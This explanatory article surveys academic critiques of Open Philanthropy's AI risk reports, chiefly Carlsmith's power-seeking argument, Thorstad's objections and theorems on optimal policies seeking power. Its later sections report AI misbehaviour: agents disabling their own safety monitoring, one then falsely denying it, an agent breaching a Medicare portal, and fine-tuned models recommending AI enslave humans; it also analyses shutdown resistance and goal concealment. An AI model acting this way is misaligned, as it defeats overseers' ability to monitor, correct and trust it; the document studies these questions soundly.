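# Academic philosophers' critiques of philanthropy-funded AI risk reports

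## The reports, the foundation behind them and the philosophers who objected

Between 2020 and 2023 Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaking foundation, published a series of long reports on advanced artificial intelligence. Its own staff wrote them to estimate when AI would become able to transform the world economy, how quickly the change would come, and how likely AI systems were to take control of the future away from humanity. The foundation published the reports online rather than in academic journals. Several academic philosophers objected to them. The most persistent has been David Thorstad of Vanderbilt University, who argues that the main premises lack support and that the probabilities have very little basis.

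### A grantmaker that wrote research

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). For most of its history it worked mainly as "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures, in the words of *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). It started funding AI safety in 2015. By late 2025 it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion across all its causes, from malaria vaccines to farm animal welfare. On 18 November 2025 the foundation changed its name to Coefficient Giving.

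A foundation that has to choose between malaria and AI safety needs some view of how much is at stake in AI. If AI that could transform the economy is a century away, or will be easy to control, the money probably does more good elsewhere. From about 2019, Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team worked on the beliefs behind these choices. Joe Carlsmith, who joined the team at the start and later led it, recalls in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that one early summary of the hypotheses it was investigating was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." He writes that the team took GiveWell's public write-ups on anti-malarial bednets as its model, so that a thoughtful reader who did not trust the staff could follow the reasoning and either accept it or tell them where it went wrong. By that standard, the philosophers' objections are the kind of response the team was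 asking for.

The reports did not represent the views of the foundation as a whole. Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* says that the foundation has no "institutional view" on AI and that its staff and grantees often disagree.

### Three reports: soon, bad and fast

Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines*, posted in September 2020 and known as the "biological anchors" report, is about when transformative AI will arrive. By "transformative" she meant AI that could raise world economic growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30% if people used it wherever it was profitable. Cotra has a degree in electrical engineering and computer science from Berkeley.

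Cotra estimated when companies would be able to afford to train a transformative system. AI systems learn through a huge amount of trial and error, called training, and its cost depends on how big the system is and how long each trial takes. Cotra based her size estimate on the human brain and assumed that a transformative system would need to be about ten times as large, in case artificial systems turned out less efficient than brains. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky writes in *Forecasting transformative AI* that if each attempt at the hardest tasks takes days or months, training such a system would have cost roughly a million trillion dollars in 2021. Cotra projected how fast computing would get cheaper and how much companies would become able to spend, and looked for the year in which they could afford the training. She repeated this under several assumptions and combined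 the results into a single probability distribution. Karnofsky reports that technical reviewers found her treatment of task length the most contentious part.

According to Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), the model gave a probability of roughly 15% by 2036, with a median of about 2050. (Karnofsky's summary puts the median slightly later, at about 2055.) In the same update, Cotra moved her own median earlier, to about 2040. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander judged that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", mainly because algorithms had improved faster than the report assumed. But Alexander treats the report as a forecast of human-level AI, and Cotra's economic threshold is harder to reach, so the size of her error depends partly on which threshold is used.

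*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) drew most of the philosophers' attention. It addresses a different question, whether AI systems with faulty objectives will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Carlsmith chose that year because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see it. His method is mostly that of analytic philosophy. He breaks the worry into premises and examines them one at a time, but he also assigns each a probability, which is less usual in philosophy. His overall estimate was about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. According to his Open Philanthropy staff page, *Joe Carlsmith*, he has a bachelor's degree in philosophy from Yale and a doctorate in the subject from Oxford. In November 2025 he moved to the AI company Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models.

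*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023) is about how fast the change would be once it was under way. Tom Davidson, who studied physics and philosophy at Oxford, measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. He calculates this time by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is the increase in "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) that developers would need to train the more capable AI. His best guess was a factor of 10,000, but he thought anything from ten to a hundred million plausible.

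Davidson first estimated the speed with a simple calculation in which only human investment drives progress, and got about eight years. A fuller economic model, in which AI also speeds up AI research, cut this to five. When he ran that model many times with varied inputs, the median was about three years, with a tenth of the runs finishing in under ten months and a tenth taking more than twelve years. Davidson calls the 20% starting point "fairly arbitrary" and notes that the model leaves out data as an input and ignores delays in putting AI to use.

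### Carlsmith's argument and its arithmetic

The numbers in the Carlsmith report are credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks rain is somewhat more likely than not might have a credence of 0.6 in rain. Credences need not come from counting past cases, and Carlsmith's do not. He calls them subjective and "highly-unstable".

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, persuasion or military strategy. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, and it understands with reasonable accuracy how gaining power would affect those objectives. A human counterpart would be an executive who is the company's best strategist, plans ahead, and understands what a seat on the board would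 allow. A chess program is not an APS system, even though it outplays every human and plans its moves, because winning at chess brings little power and the program has no picture of the world beyond the board.

Misalignment means that an AI has goals, or behaves in ways, that its designers did not intend, because of a fault in its objectives. In his March 2022 lecture, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Carlsmith uses the example of an employee to distinguish misalignment from incompetence. An employee who cleverly steals the company's money is misaligned but perfectly competent, while one who gives a bad presentation has failed through incompetence.

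The link from misalignment to danger is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will find the same means useful, including power, and so pursue them. For example, people who want to raise a family, sail round the world or build a church all have a use for money. Staying in operation is another such means. Carlsmith quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A machine with a task it cannot finish once it is off has a reason to resist being switched off, even if it does not value its own survival.

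With these terms in hand, the six premises are fairly simple to state. The right-hand column multiplies the credences together from the top down.

| Premise (all by 2070) | Credence, given the premises above it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
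| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's credences can be multiplied only because each is conditional on the premises before it. A traveller who thinks the first train has a 30% chance of running late, and that a late train would create a 50% chance of missing the connection, should see a 15% chance of missing it for that reason. Similarly, Carlsmith's 40% credence that AI would disempower humanity assumed that developers had already built and released misaligned APS systems, and that those systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage. His credence that all of those conditions would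 be met was 13.5%.

The structure also lets a critic calculate how much an objection would change the total. Since the total is a product, halving one credence halves it. Doubts about instrumental convergence bear on both the third and the fourth premise, and a reader who halved those two credences and left the others alone would end up at about 1.3%. The estimate can fall a long way even if no premise is false. It can also rise, and a reader who put 80% on the third premise instead of 40% would get a little over 10%.

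By the time of the 2022 lecture, Carlsmith himself had raised his total estimate to somewhere above 10%. He had become more worried about premises two to five in particular, but had not settled on new figures for each step. He has never claimed much precision, and in the discussion beneath his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) he gave a range of 0.1% to 40%.

He also worried that the format makes the estimate too low. Someone who is reluctant to be very confident about any one premise will get a small product simply by listing enough of them, and how many to list is to some degree arbitrary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thinks catastrophe far more likely than Carlsmith does, accuses the report of a "Multiple Stage Fallacy" for this reason in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). Carlsmith had replied to earlier critics that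 refusing to split a claim into steps can hide how many things must all go wrong together. He also added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises. Critics have thus attacked the 5% figure as too low as well as too high, and the academic philosophers mostly argue that it is too high.

### The philosophers

Thorstad, David Wallace, Ben Levinstein and Christian Tarsney, four of the philosophers most relevant to this topic, reviewed the Carlsmith report at Open Philanthropy's request. They gave very different estimates of the risk, and not all of them oppose the report.

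Thorstad, an assistant professor at Vanderbilt, works on bounded rationality (how agents with limited time and information ought to reason) and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now). Wallace holds a chair in the philosophy of science at the University of Pittsburgh. He trained as a theoretical physicist and is best known for his work on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. Levinstein, of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, is a formal epistemologist, which means he uses probability theory to study rational belief. He has also written about whether language models have beliefs. Davidson thanks him for comments on the takeoff report. Tarsney, who was at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute when he wrote his review, specialises in ethics and decision theory (the formal study of rational choice).

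J. Dmitri Gallow, of the University of Southern California, works on causation, probability and decision theory, and has examined whether instrumental convergence follows from the theory of rational choice. Richard Yetter Chappell, a moral philosopher at the University of Miami who defends utilitarianism, takes the other side. He argues that people should act on a modest probability of catastrophe even when nobody can calculate it rigorously.

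Between them, the critics make three main complaints. The first is that the reports assert premises without supporting them, above all the premise that advanced AI systems would seek power over humans. The second is that the probabilities have no empirical basis, because there is no record of past AI takeovers, or of anything much like them, from which to derive a figure such as 40%. The third is that the reports gained their influence without the anonymous peer review that a journal would require, although a version of the Carlsmith report was published in an academic book in 2025.

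One reply to these critics is that philosophers with no training in machine learning lack the standing to judge forecasts about it. At the 2022 lecture, an audience member raised the same objection to Carlsmith, pointing out that he had not worked on AI either and asking what qualified him to discuss it. Carlsmith called the question reasonable. He answered that many of the issues are not "that sensitive to the technical details" of how developers currently train AI, and that the technical researchers he talked to argued about the risk at the same abstract level as he did. He granted that expertise matters more when the subject is a specific proposal for aligning a system. If he is right, a lack of technical training does not disqualify his critics from debating the risk at that abstract level.

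## The objection that the power-seeking premise is not supported

The Carlsmith report's third and fourth premises depend on the idea that AI systems with faulty objectives would try to gain power over people. Thorstad's main objection is that nobody has given a good argument for this. He accepts that power would be useful to an AI system, but denies that this shows the system would pursue it, let alone enough of it to disempower humanity permanently.

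He raised the objection in 2023 in his blog series *Exaggerating the risks*, in three posts on the Carlsmith report. He developed it in a November 2024 working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and gave a more careful version in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

### Three claims of increasing strength

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave instrumental convergence its best-known formulation in 2012. Thorstad points out that Bostrom made two claims there, one about what is useful to agents and one about what they will do, and inferred the second from the first. He separates the two and adds a stronger one:

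- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

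Thorstad has little objection to Goal Realization. In 2023 he called a version of it nearly trivial, since toddlers and toads would also be better placed to achieve their goals if they controlled more resources. But Goal Realization is about what would help an agent achieve a goal, while Goal Pursuit is about what agents will do, and agents usually have several goals at once. Thorstad gives the example that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The condition that he could get away with it rules out fear of prison as the explanation.

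Thorstad thinks that even Goal Pursuit is too weak to support a prediction of catastrophe. He pursues money himself, since he hopes to receive his monthly pay. Most people pursue money and other forms of power to some extent, but far fewer do so at great expense to others, and hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because people expect to fail, but also because most of them find the idea of ruling the world unappealing. To establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, someone would have to show that AI systems would care so little about the consequences for people that they would accept humanity's disempowerment in order to gain power.

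Carlsmith may not need a claim this strong. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit holds that a wide range of agents would be *likely* to go that far. Carlsmith's fourth premise is only about some of the systems that developers deploy, and he gave the whole argument a credence of about 5%. A single very capable system could leave people with very little power, as could many systems that each took a modest amount. Still, he put 40% on the third premise and 65% on the fourth, and credences that high need reasons. Thorstad is right that the usefulness of power does not justify them by itself.

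### Whether Carlsmith makes the inference

In 2023 Thorstad complained that Carlsmith mostly argued that power would be useful, and that readers had "literally not seen an argument" that AI systems would seek enough of it to disempower everyone. Carlsmith's report supports part of this complaint.

Carlsmith states instrumental convergence as a hypothesis about behaviour. Roughly, if a misaligned APS system's misbehaviour in some circumstances involves strategic planning towards faulty objectives, then "in general and by default" people should expect it to seek power in unintended ways in some circumstances too. His main reason is that power is "almost by definition" useful for achieving objectives. A system with faulty objectives therefore has some incentive to gain power, and its strategic awareness enables it to notice and respond to that incentive. This argument moves from Goal Realization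 to Goal Pursuit.

Carlsmith calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim and describes a possible exception. Suppose an AI system runs an electrical grid, and a fault in its objectives leads it to supply only town A during certain storms, when it should also supply town B. The system might plan carefully to supply town A without considering plans that involve, say, hacking into extra computers. Carlsmith allows that training systems like this could turn out to be easy, but it feels to him like "a delicate dance", because the system would have to keep overlooking a means that it was able to recognise.

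He also anticipates an objection close to the bank-robbery example, that people are not usually very power-hungry. He answers that it depends on how much effort getting power takes. Few people would find it worth devoting themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. This is a good reply to someone who says that people do not want power, since it shows that they will take it when doing so is easy. It is a weaker reply to Thorstad, because picking up a cheque harms nobody, so the example does not show that people will harm others to gain power.

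Carlsmith's definitions leave another gap in the hypothesis. He counts a system as fully aligned only if faulty objectives would never make it misbehave in response to any input that the laws of physics allow. Almost any system will fall short of that standard, but the conclusion is only that the system would seek power in response to *some* possible input, perhaps one it will never receive. For a catastrophe, the system has to seek power in response to inputs it actually receives.

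Carlsmith addresses those situations in a later part of the report, on the difficulty of controlling a system's objectives, capabilities and circumstances. One of his examples is a contractor called Bob, who wants money for himself. This is no problem for the client, who pays Bob for his work and keeps him away from the company's bank account. The law also gives Bob a reason not to steal. If Bob were a much better hacker, these precautions would protect the client less. The report therefore contains more than an argument from usefulness, but in a later online discussion Carlsmith described this part as "more of a catalog of challenges than a direct argument", and agreed that the report's treatment of instrumental convergence was one of its weakest parts.

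### Fire exits and couch potatoes

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, had raised the same point with Carlsmith when reviewing the report. He explained his doubts in response to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, and Carlsmith replied in the same document. Garfinkel accepted that for the vast majority of possible objectives, the best policy would involve harmful ways of gaining power, but he did not see why a system with *some* flaw in its objectives should be expected to have a flaw that leads to such behavior.

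His example is a misaligned system that does not seek power. Its developers want it not to hurt people and not to walk through doors marked "FIRE EXIT". During training they penalise anything close to violence, in many different situations. But the training environment has only one fire exit, so the system learns to avoid only that door. In a new building it walks through fire exits but still hurts nobody.

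Carlsmith thought this a useful example. The system gives too little weight to a rule about doors, and he agreed that this kind of fault does not clearly give it a reason to seek power. He drew what he called a "hazy contrast" between objectives to bring about certain outcomes and objectives about how to behave, and said that power-seeking seems more closely connected with the first kind. He also said it might be better to ask directly how likely a system is to seek power, without first asking whether it is misaligned at all. That is a substantial concession, because a system can be misaligned in many ways that have nothing to do with power.

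Carlsmith conceded less over Garfinkel's example of a couch potato, someone who spends most of the day at home playing video games. A couch potato makes plans and knows what power could bring, but does not try to take over anything. Carlsmith replied that a couch potato would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars. More importantly, he argued, developers have to build something as unthreatening as a couch potato that also far outperforms people at science, military strategy and persuasion. He thought even ordinary objectives might become worrying at that level of ability. But he granted that people who are very good at science can be rather like couch potatoes in other respects, so it is not that hard to imagine greater scientific ability without much more desire for power.

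### When seeking power would be rational

In a later essay, Carlsmith writes that he had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some of his earlier work. For an AI system to try to seize power, its best plan for doing so has to look better to it, all things considered, than its best plan that does not involve seizing power. It is not enough that one part of its motivations gives it some reason to seek power.

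He illustrates this with an employee who is thinking of hacking into her company's payment system. She believes she has a 50% chance of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she will have about $10 million but will have to live abroad under a false name. If the police catch her, she will be much worse off than if she had carried on with her job. She will also have to lie and steal, which she may dislike. Whether the theft makes sense for her depends on how she feels about these things, as well as on the odds.

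Carlsmith presents the comparison as a diagram, but it can also be written roughly as an inequality. Let *p* be her chance of success, *A* the value she places on the prize, *I* her dislike of what she would have to do to get it, *F* how bad failure would be for her, and *S* the value of keeping her job. The theft is rational for her only if

*p*(*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*.

With illustrative values of *A* = 10, *I* = 3, *F* = 8 and *S* = 2, the left-hand side at even odds is 3.5 − 4 = −0.5, so she should keep her job. If her chance of success rises to 99%, the left-hand side becomes about 6.9 and theft is clearly the better option, although her desire for the money and her dislike of stealing have not changed. In Thorstad's bank robbery example, success is certain but *I* is very large. Carlsmith's framework therefore accounts for the scruples that Thorstad said the original argument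 ignored.

The framework also shows where the original argument works best. Carlsmith considers a superintelligent system that could take over the world very easily and in many ways. Such a system would have little reason to worry about failure, and could probably find a route to takeover that its scruples did not rule out. With *p* close to 1 and *I* close to 0, its choice depends only on whether it would get more of what it wants by taking over. Tarsney (2025) reaches a related conclusion formally in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thinks it may be of limited use for prediction unless one knows something about the agent's final goals. The claim is more predictive, he argues, for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. For systems that could not take over so easily, Carlsmith has acknowledged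 that he does not know of a "very clean argument" that they would seek power in problematic ways.

Even a very powerful system might not seek power. Having many routes to power would help it get around an aversion to lying or killing, but not an aversion to disempowering people. A system that strongly preferred people to remain in control of their future would place little value on taking control, even if it could do so gently. Thorstad makes this point about world domination, which most people would not want even if getting it required no sacrifice. Much therefore depends on whether developers are likely to build powerful systems that do not mind disempowering people, or mind it too little.

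### The argument from misalignment

Thorstad calls the usual argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit the "argument from misalignment". It has two premises. The first, Misaligned Deployment, is that humanity will soon develop and deploy a wide range of misaligned AI agents. The second, Misaligned Disempowerment, is that misaligned agents would likely pursue power, or something like it, to a catastrophic degree.

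The argument requires "misaligned" to mean the same thing in both premises. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, because people would not want it to have that goal. Misaligned Deployment is very plausible if it covers flaws that small, but nobody thinks a mild preference for green tea would lead to the overthrow of humanity. Misaligned Disempowerment is plausible only if the flaw is drastic. Thorstad suggests that the system might see far too little wrong with disempowering people, or might value some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm. If "misaligned" refers to flaws this drastic, Misaligned Deployment needs evidence.

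Thorstad considers three reasons for expecting flaws this serious. One is reward mis-specification. Developers cannot write down exactly what they value, so in training they often reward something simpler that usually goes along with it. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Stuart Russell gives a hypothetical example in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone on Earth tumours to test more treatments.

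Goal misgeneralization can happen even when developers reward the right thing. An agent may learn a goal that leads to good results in training but bad results elsewhere. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, and it also learned to collect keys for their own sake. In an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

Both problems would matter less if developers could always spot bad goals before deploying a system. But developers still find it hard to infer a system's goals from its internal workings, and a system with bad goals might have an incentive to hide them.

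Thorstad accepts that faults of all these kinds will occur, and that some will escape detection. He objects that nobody has shown they will grow as large as the argument requires. Many of the examples involve very simple systems, and he does not think we can learn much from them about a language model trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge. As systems become more capable and encounter a wider range of situations, he expects misgeneralization to become rarer and less severe, "much as it does in humans". He concludes that the leading arguments for catastrophic misalignment fail, but he does not claim to have proved that it will not happen.

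Garfinkel's review supports Thorstad here by arguing that how useful a kind of power is does not determine how hard it is to train a system not to seek it. In the review's example, a self-driving toy car can either switch its engine on or leave it off. Switching it on makes a huge number of journeys possible, so it is the best move for most goals the car might have. But if people penalise the car whenever it starts the engine, it will soon stay where it is. Giving the car many more speeds would make starting the engine even more useful without making the training any harder.

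Garfinkel doubts that the conclusion changes for real systems, which are more complicated than toy cars. He argues that ordinary training could turn a helpful assistant into one that tries to seize power only if its supervisors rewarded a long series of increasingly alarming behaviours. He also thinks human ambition is a poor guide to AI, because violence was often advantageous in human evolution, whereas developers would almost never reward it. He is less confident about systems that plan, since a system could work out a dangerous strategy in internal simulations, where nobody would see the early attempts.

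Carlsmith replied that he was much more worried about people rewarding good behaviour that a system produced for bad reasons, such as to gain power later, than about them rewarding visibly bad behaviour. An embezzler, for example, may be a model employee until she is given the password to the accounts. Rewarding a system for such behaviour may strengthen the bad motive along with the behaviour.

He did agree that developers might be able to train systems to dislike power-seeking directly, even if the systems' objectives were imperfect in other ways, and called this one of his main sources of optimism. Success would depend on whether developers could define the behaviour they wanted to prevent and whether the aversion would last as the systems became more capable. Training systems to avoid everything that resembles power-seeking would not work, because a useful system has to do some of those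 things, such as acquiring new information. Garfinkel and Carlsmith therefore agree that this kind of training might be enough, but disagree about how likely it is to keep working.

### What GPT-4o's answers are evidence of

Thorstad thinks language models are unlikely to make such crude mistakes, and to support this he tried Russell's cancer example on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best. He asked it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model answered that it would not, because its goal would be to eradicate suffering and save lives without creating "unnecessary harm". It also rejected collecting keys and ignoring chests.

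These answers are good evidence against the particular fear that an advanced AI system would follow an instruction literally because it had no idea what people wanted. Language models have some idea, and GPT-4o took account of aims that Thorstad had left out of his instruction. This makes Russell's example less convincing as a prediction about systems built on language models.

GPT-4o's answers are much weaker evidence about what a system would do if a rule stood in the way of finishing a task. People who embezzle money generally know that embezzlement is wrong, and most could explain why. GPT-4o was answering a question about ethics, with nothing at stake. Thorstad himself also writes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity "would hardly serve its goals by telling us of its plans". If so, one would expect a reassuring answer both from a well-behaved system and from a badly behaved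 one that was concealing its goals. There is no reason to think that GPT-4o was concealing anything, but asking it is not a good way to check.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues, 2025) also reports an experiment on GPT-4o. The researchers gave the model a small amount of extra training on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including some that recommended that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost no misaligned answers.

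The researchers also ran a version in which the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, a computer security class. The code was just as flawed, but the model did not become broadly misaligned. So learning to write insecure code was not enough to produce the effect, and the apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered.

Training GPT-4o on a few thousand pieces of code probably changed how it behaved without erasing what it had learned about ethics. If so, a model that understands a norm may still stop following it. The result also counts against Thorstad's suggestion that misgeneralization is mainly a problem for simple systems, since GPT-4o had very broad training and still generalized from a narrow task in a way that surprised the researchers.

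This is limited evidence for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The retrained model answered most questions normally, and recommending the enslavement of humanity in a conversation is very different from planning it. The researchers also chose the harmful training examples deliberately. A developer would try to filter such material out, although a filter might miss some. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic, October 2026) found that training data could pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. That was also a stress test, in which the researchers told another model to write such data and allowed it many attempts.

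OpenAI's disclosures are more informative in one respect, because they describe what AI agents did while working. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) that the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October. In a case from June, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026).

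Four days after the Fortune count, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News (October 2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, reported that the company thought this could be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

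Carlsmith lists interfering with monitoring among the forms that unintended power-seeking might take. The cases do not necessarily prove him right about Goal Pursuit, even for some systems, because an agent that wrongly believes it has permission may have misunderstood its instructions, and his definition of misalignment excludes such mistakes. The false denial is harder to explain as a misunderstanding, though it could be either concealment or an inaccurate account of what the agent had done. It is difficult to say how much the cases support him without knowing why the agents acted as they did.

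The OpenAI cases give some support to the distinction between understanding a norm and acting on it. If over-persistence is the right explanation, the agents put finishing a task ahead of a safeguard. Thorstad allows that he would sometimes bend his own scruples, and says only that he would not abandon them for a large gain. The OpenAI cases look more like bending. The harm was far below the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and neither the Medicare breach nor the interference with monitoring was an attempt to gain lasting control over people. The number 19 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out without incident.

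This evidence weakens Thorstad's argument from GPT-4o's answers more than it weakens his main objection. Current systems can fail to act on norms they can explain, and narrow training can make their behaviour generally worse. Neither finding shows that future systems would be misaligned on the scale that the power-seeking premise requires. Such failures would be more worrying if they became more serious as systems became more capable, and less worrying if they became rarer and milder, as Thorstad expects.

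### What would count as disempowerment

The argument also depends on what "disempowerment" means. The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three senses the word could have in arguments about AI takeover. Thorstad reports that Bales argues disempowerment in many of these senses could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. But Thorstad also lists a paper by Bales and the AI researcher Richard Ngo among those that defend the argument from misalignment.

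In his answers to Open Philanthropy, Garfinkel said he was also unsure which outcomes would count as the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity. The term clearly includes AI systems killing everyone, or governing people without giving them any say. But he could not decide whether it includes the world in Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which software copies of human minds come to dominate the economy.

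Carlsmith replied that this would depend on whether the copies counted as human and, if they did not, on how far people had intended to hand over power. He regarded it as an edge case if a long series of voluntary and mutually beneficial trades left the copies with all the power, although most people would not have wanted this on reflection. He also said he would include outcomes in which AI systems did not persecute anyone but deprived people of resources and opportunities, especially on the "cosmic scales" he expected to be possible otherwise.

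The milder the outcome, the less ruthless an AI system would have to be to bring it about. Thorstad's bank-robbery example is very effective against the prediction that a wide range of systems would kill or imprison people for power. It is less effective against the possibility that AI systems might gradually acquire most of the world's wealth through lawful trade, which would not require overcoming any scruples about theft or violence. Fairly ordinary Goal Pursuit might be enough to produce this outcome, but it is less clearly a catastrophe.

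Carlsmith gave a credence of 95% that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Few people would object to this figure if disempowerment means extinction or imprisonment. If it also includes a future in which people live comfortably on Earth while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy, the figure depends on counting the loss of a much larger future as a catastrophe. Carlsmith's definition of existential catastrophe, which concerns humanity's long-term potential, allows for this, but not everyone will accept it. A reader who thought that comfortable futures made up half of the probability of disempowerment, and who did not count them as catastrophes, would reduce Carlsmith's total from about 5.1% to about 2.6%. The total would be the same if the reader kept the 95% and excluded these futures from the definition of disempowerment, because that would halve the 40% in the previous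 premise.

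## Whether mathematics can supply the missing support

Some theorists have tried to prove mathematically that AI agents would tend to seek power. Before that, the dispute rested largely on competing intuitions. Bostrom, Russell and others predicted that highly intelligent machines would pursue power as a means to their goals, and sceptics replied that they were projecting human ambitions onto machines. A proof that the tendency follows from the structure of the choices an agent faces, whatever its psychology, would defeat that reply. Thorstad says theorists turned to proofs because the informal arguments had not convinced people.

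Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares made an early attempt to supply this support mathematically in 2015. In their model, a universe is divided into regions and an agent moves resources between them. As Thorstad describes it, the agent does not mind draining a region it is indifferent to, and prefers to drain any region whose resources would do more for its goals elsewhere. This result is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how much an AI system would care about the region where people live. Most later theorems build on a different model, by Alexander Turner and his co-authors.

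### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) models an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each of which carries a reward. At each step the agent takes an action, which determines the next state or the odds of each possible next state. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. The discount rate, γ, sets how much the agent values later rewards. An agent with γ close to 1 values them almost as much as immediate ones.

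They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For an agent in state *s*, the formula is

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that reward. It then averages over many different ways of assigning rewards to states. The fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

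Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of that state's reward, which is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states will choose the better one. The higher of two random numbers averages 2/3, so this agent has more power. We can calculate this without knowing the agent's goal.

The definition does not imply that optimal agents seek power. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which one route keeps three end states available, while another leads more directly to two of the three. The first route gives more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but it is the better choice only when the agent's favourite end state is the one the direct route misses, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise, the direct route is better because it reaches the favourite sooner.

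### What "most" means

The central claim is that in many environments "most" reward functions, which assign rewards to states, make it optimal to seek power. There are infinitely many reward functions, so the claim requires a way to count them. Turner and colleagues take any one reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each action, which they compare to a vote.

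In a small example of the vote, a patient agent must choose between three end states: shutting down, settling in the left room, and settling in the right room. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these states in six ways.

| Shutdown | Left | Right | Best end state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shutdown |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shutdown |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Left |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Left |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
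| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |

Shutdown is best in two of the six reward assignments, so avoiding it is best in most of them. The count would be the same for any three different numbers, even if the developers had carefully given shutdown the highest reward, because it includes all the other ways they could have assigned those rewards.

The general theorem covers much larger environments. In the paper's example, shutdown is one of four states where the agent can stay permanently. Turner and colleagues proved that at least half of the permutations favour avoiding shutdown, and Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised this to at least three-quarters. In the video game Pac-Man, there are thousands of ways to carry on and only one way to die immediately. They suggest that perhaps one reward function in a million would make immediate death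 the best choice.

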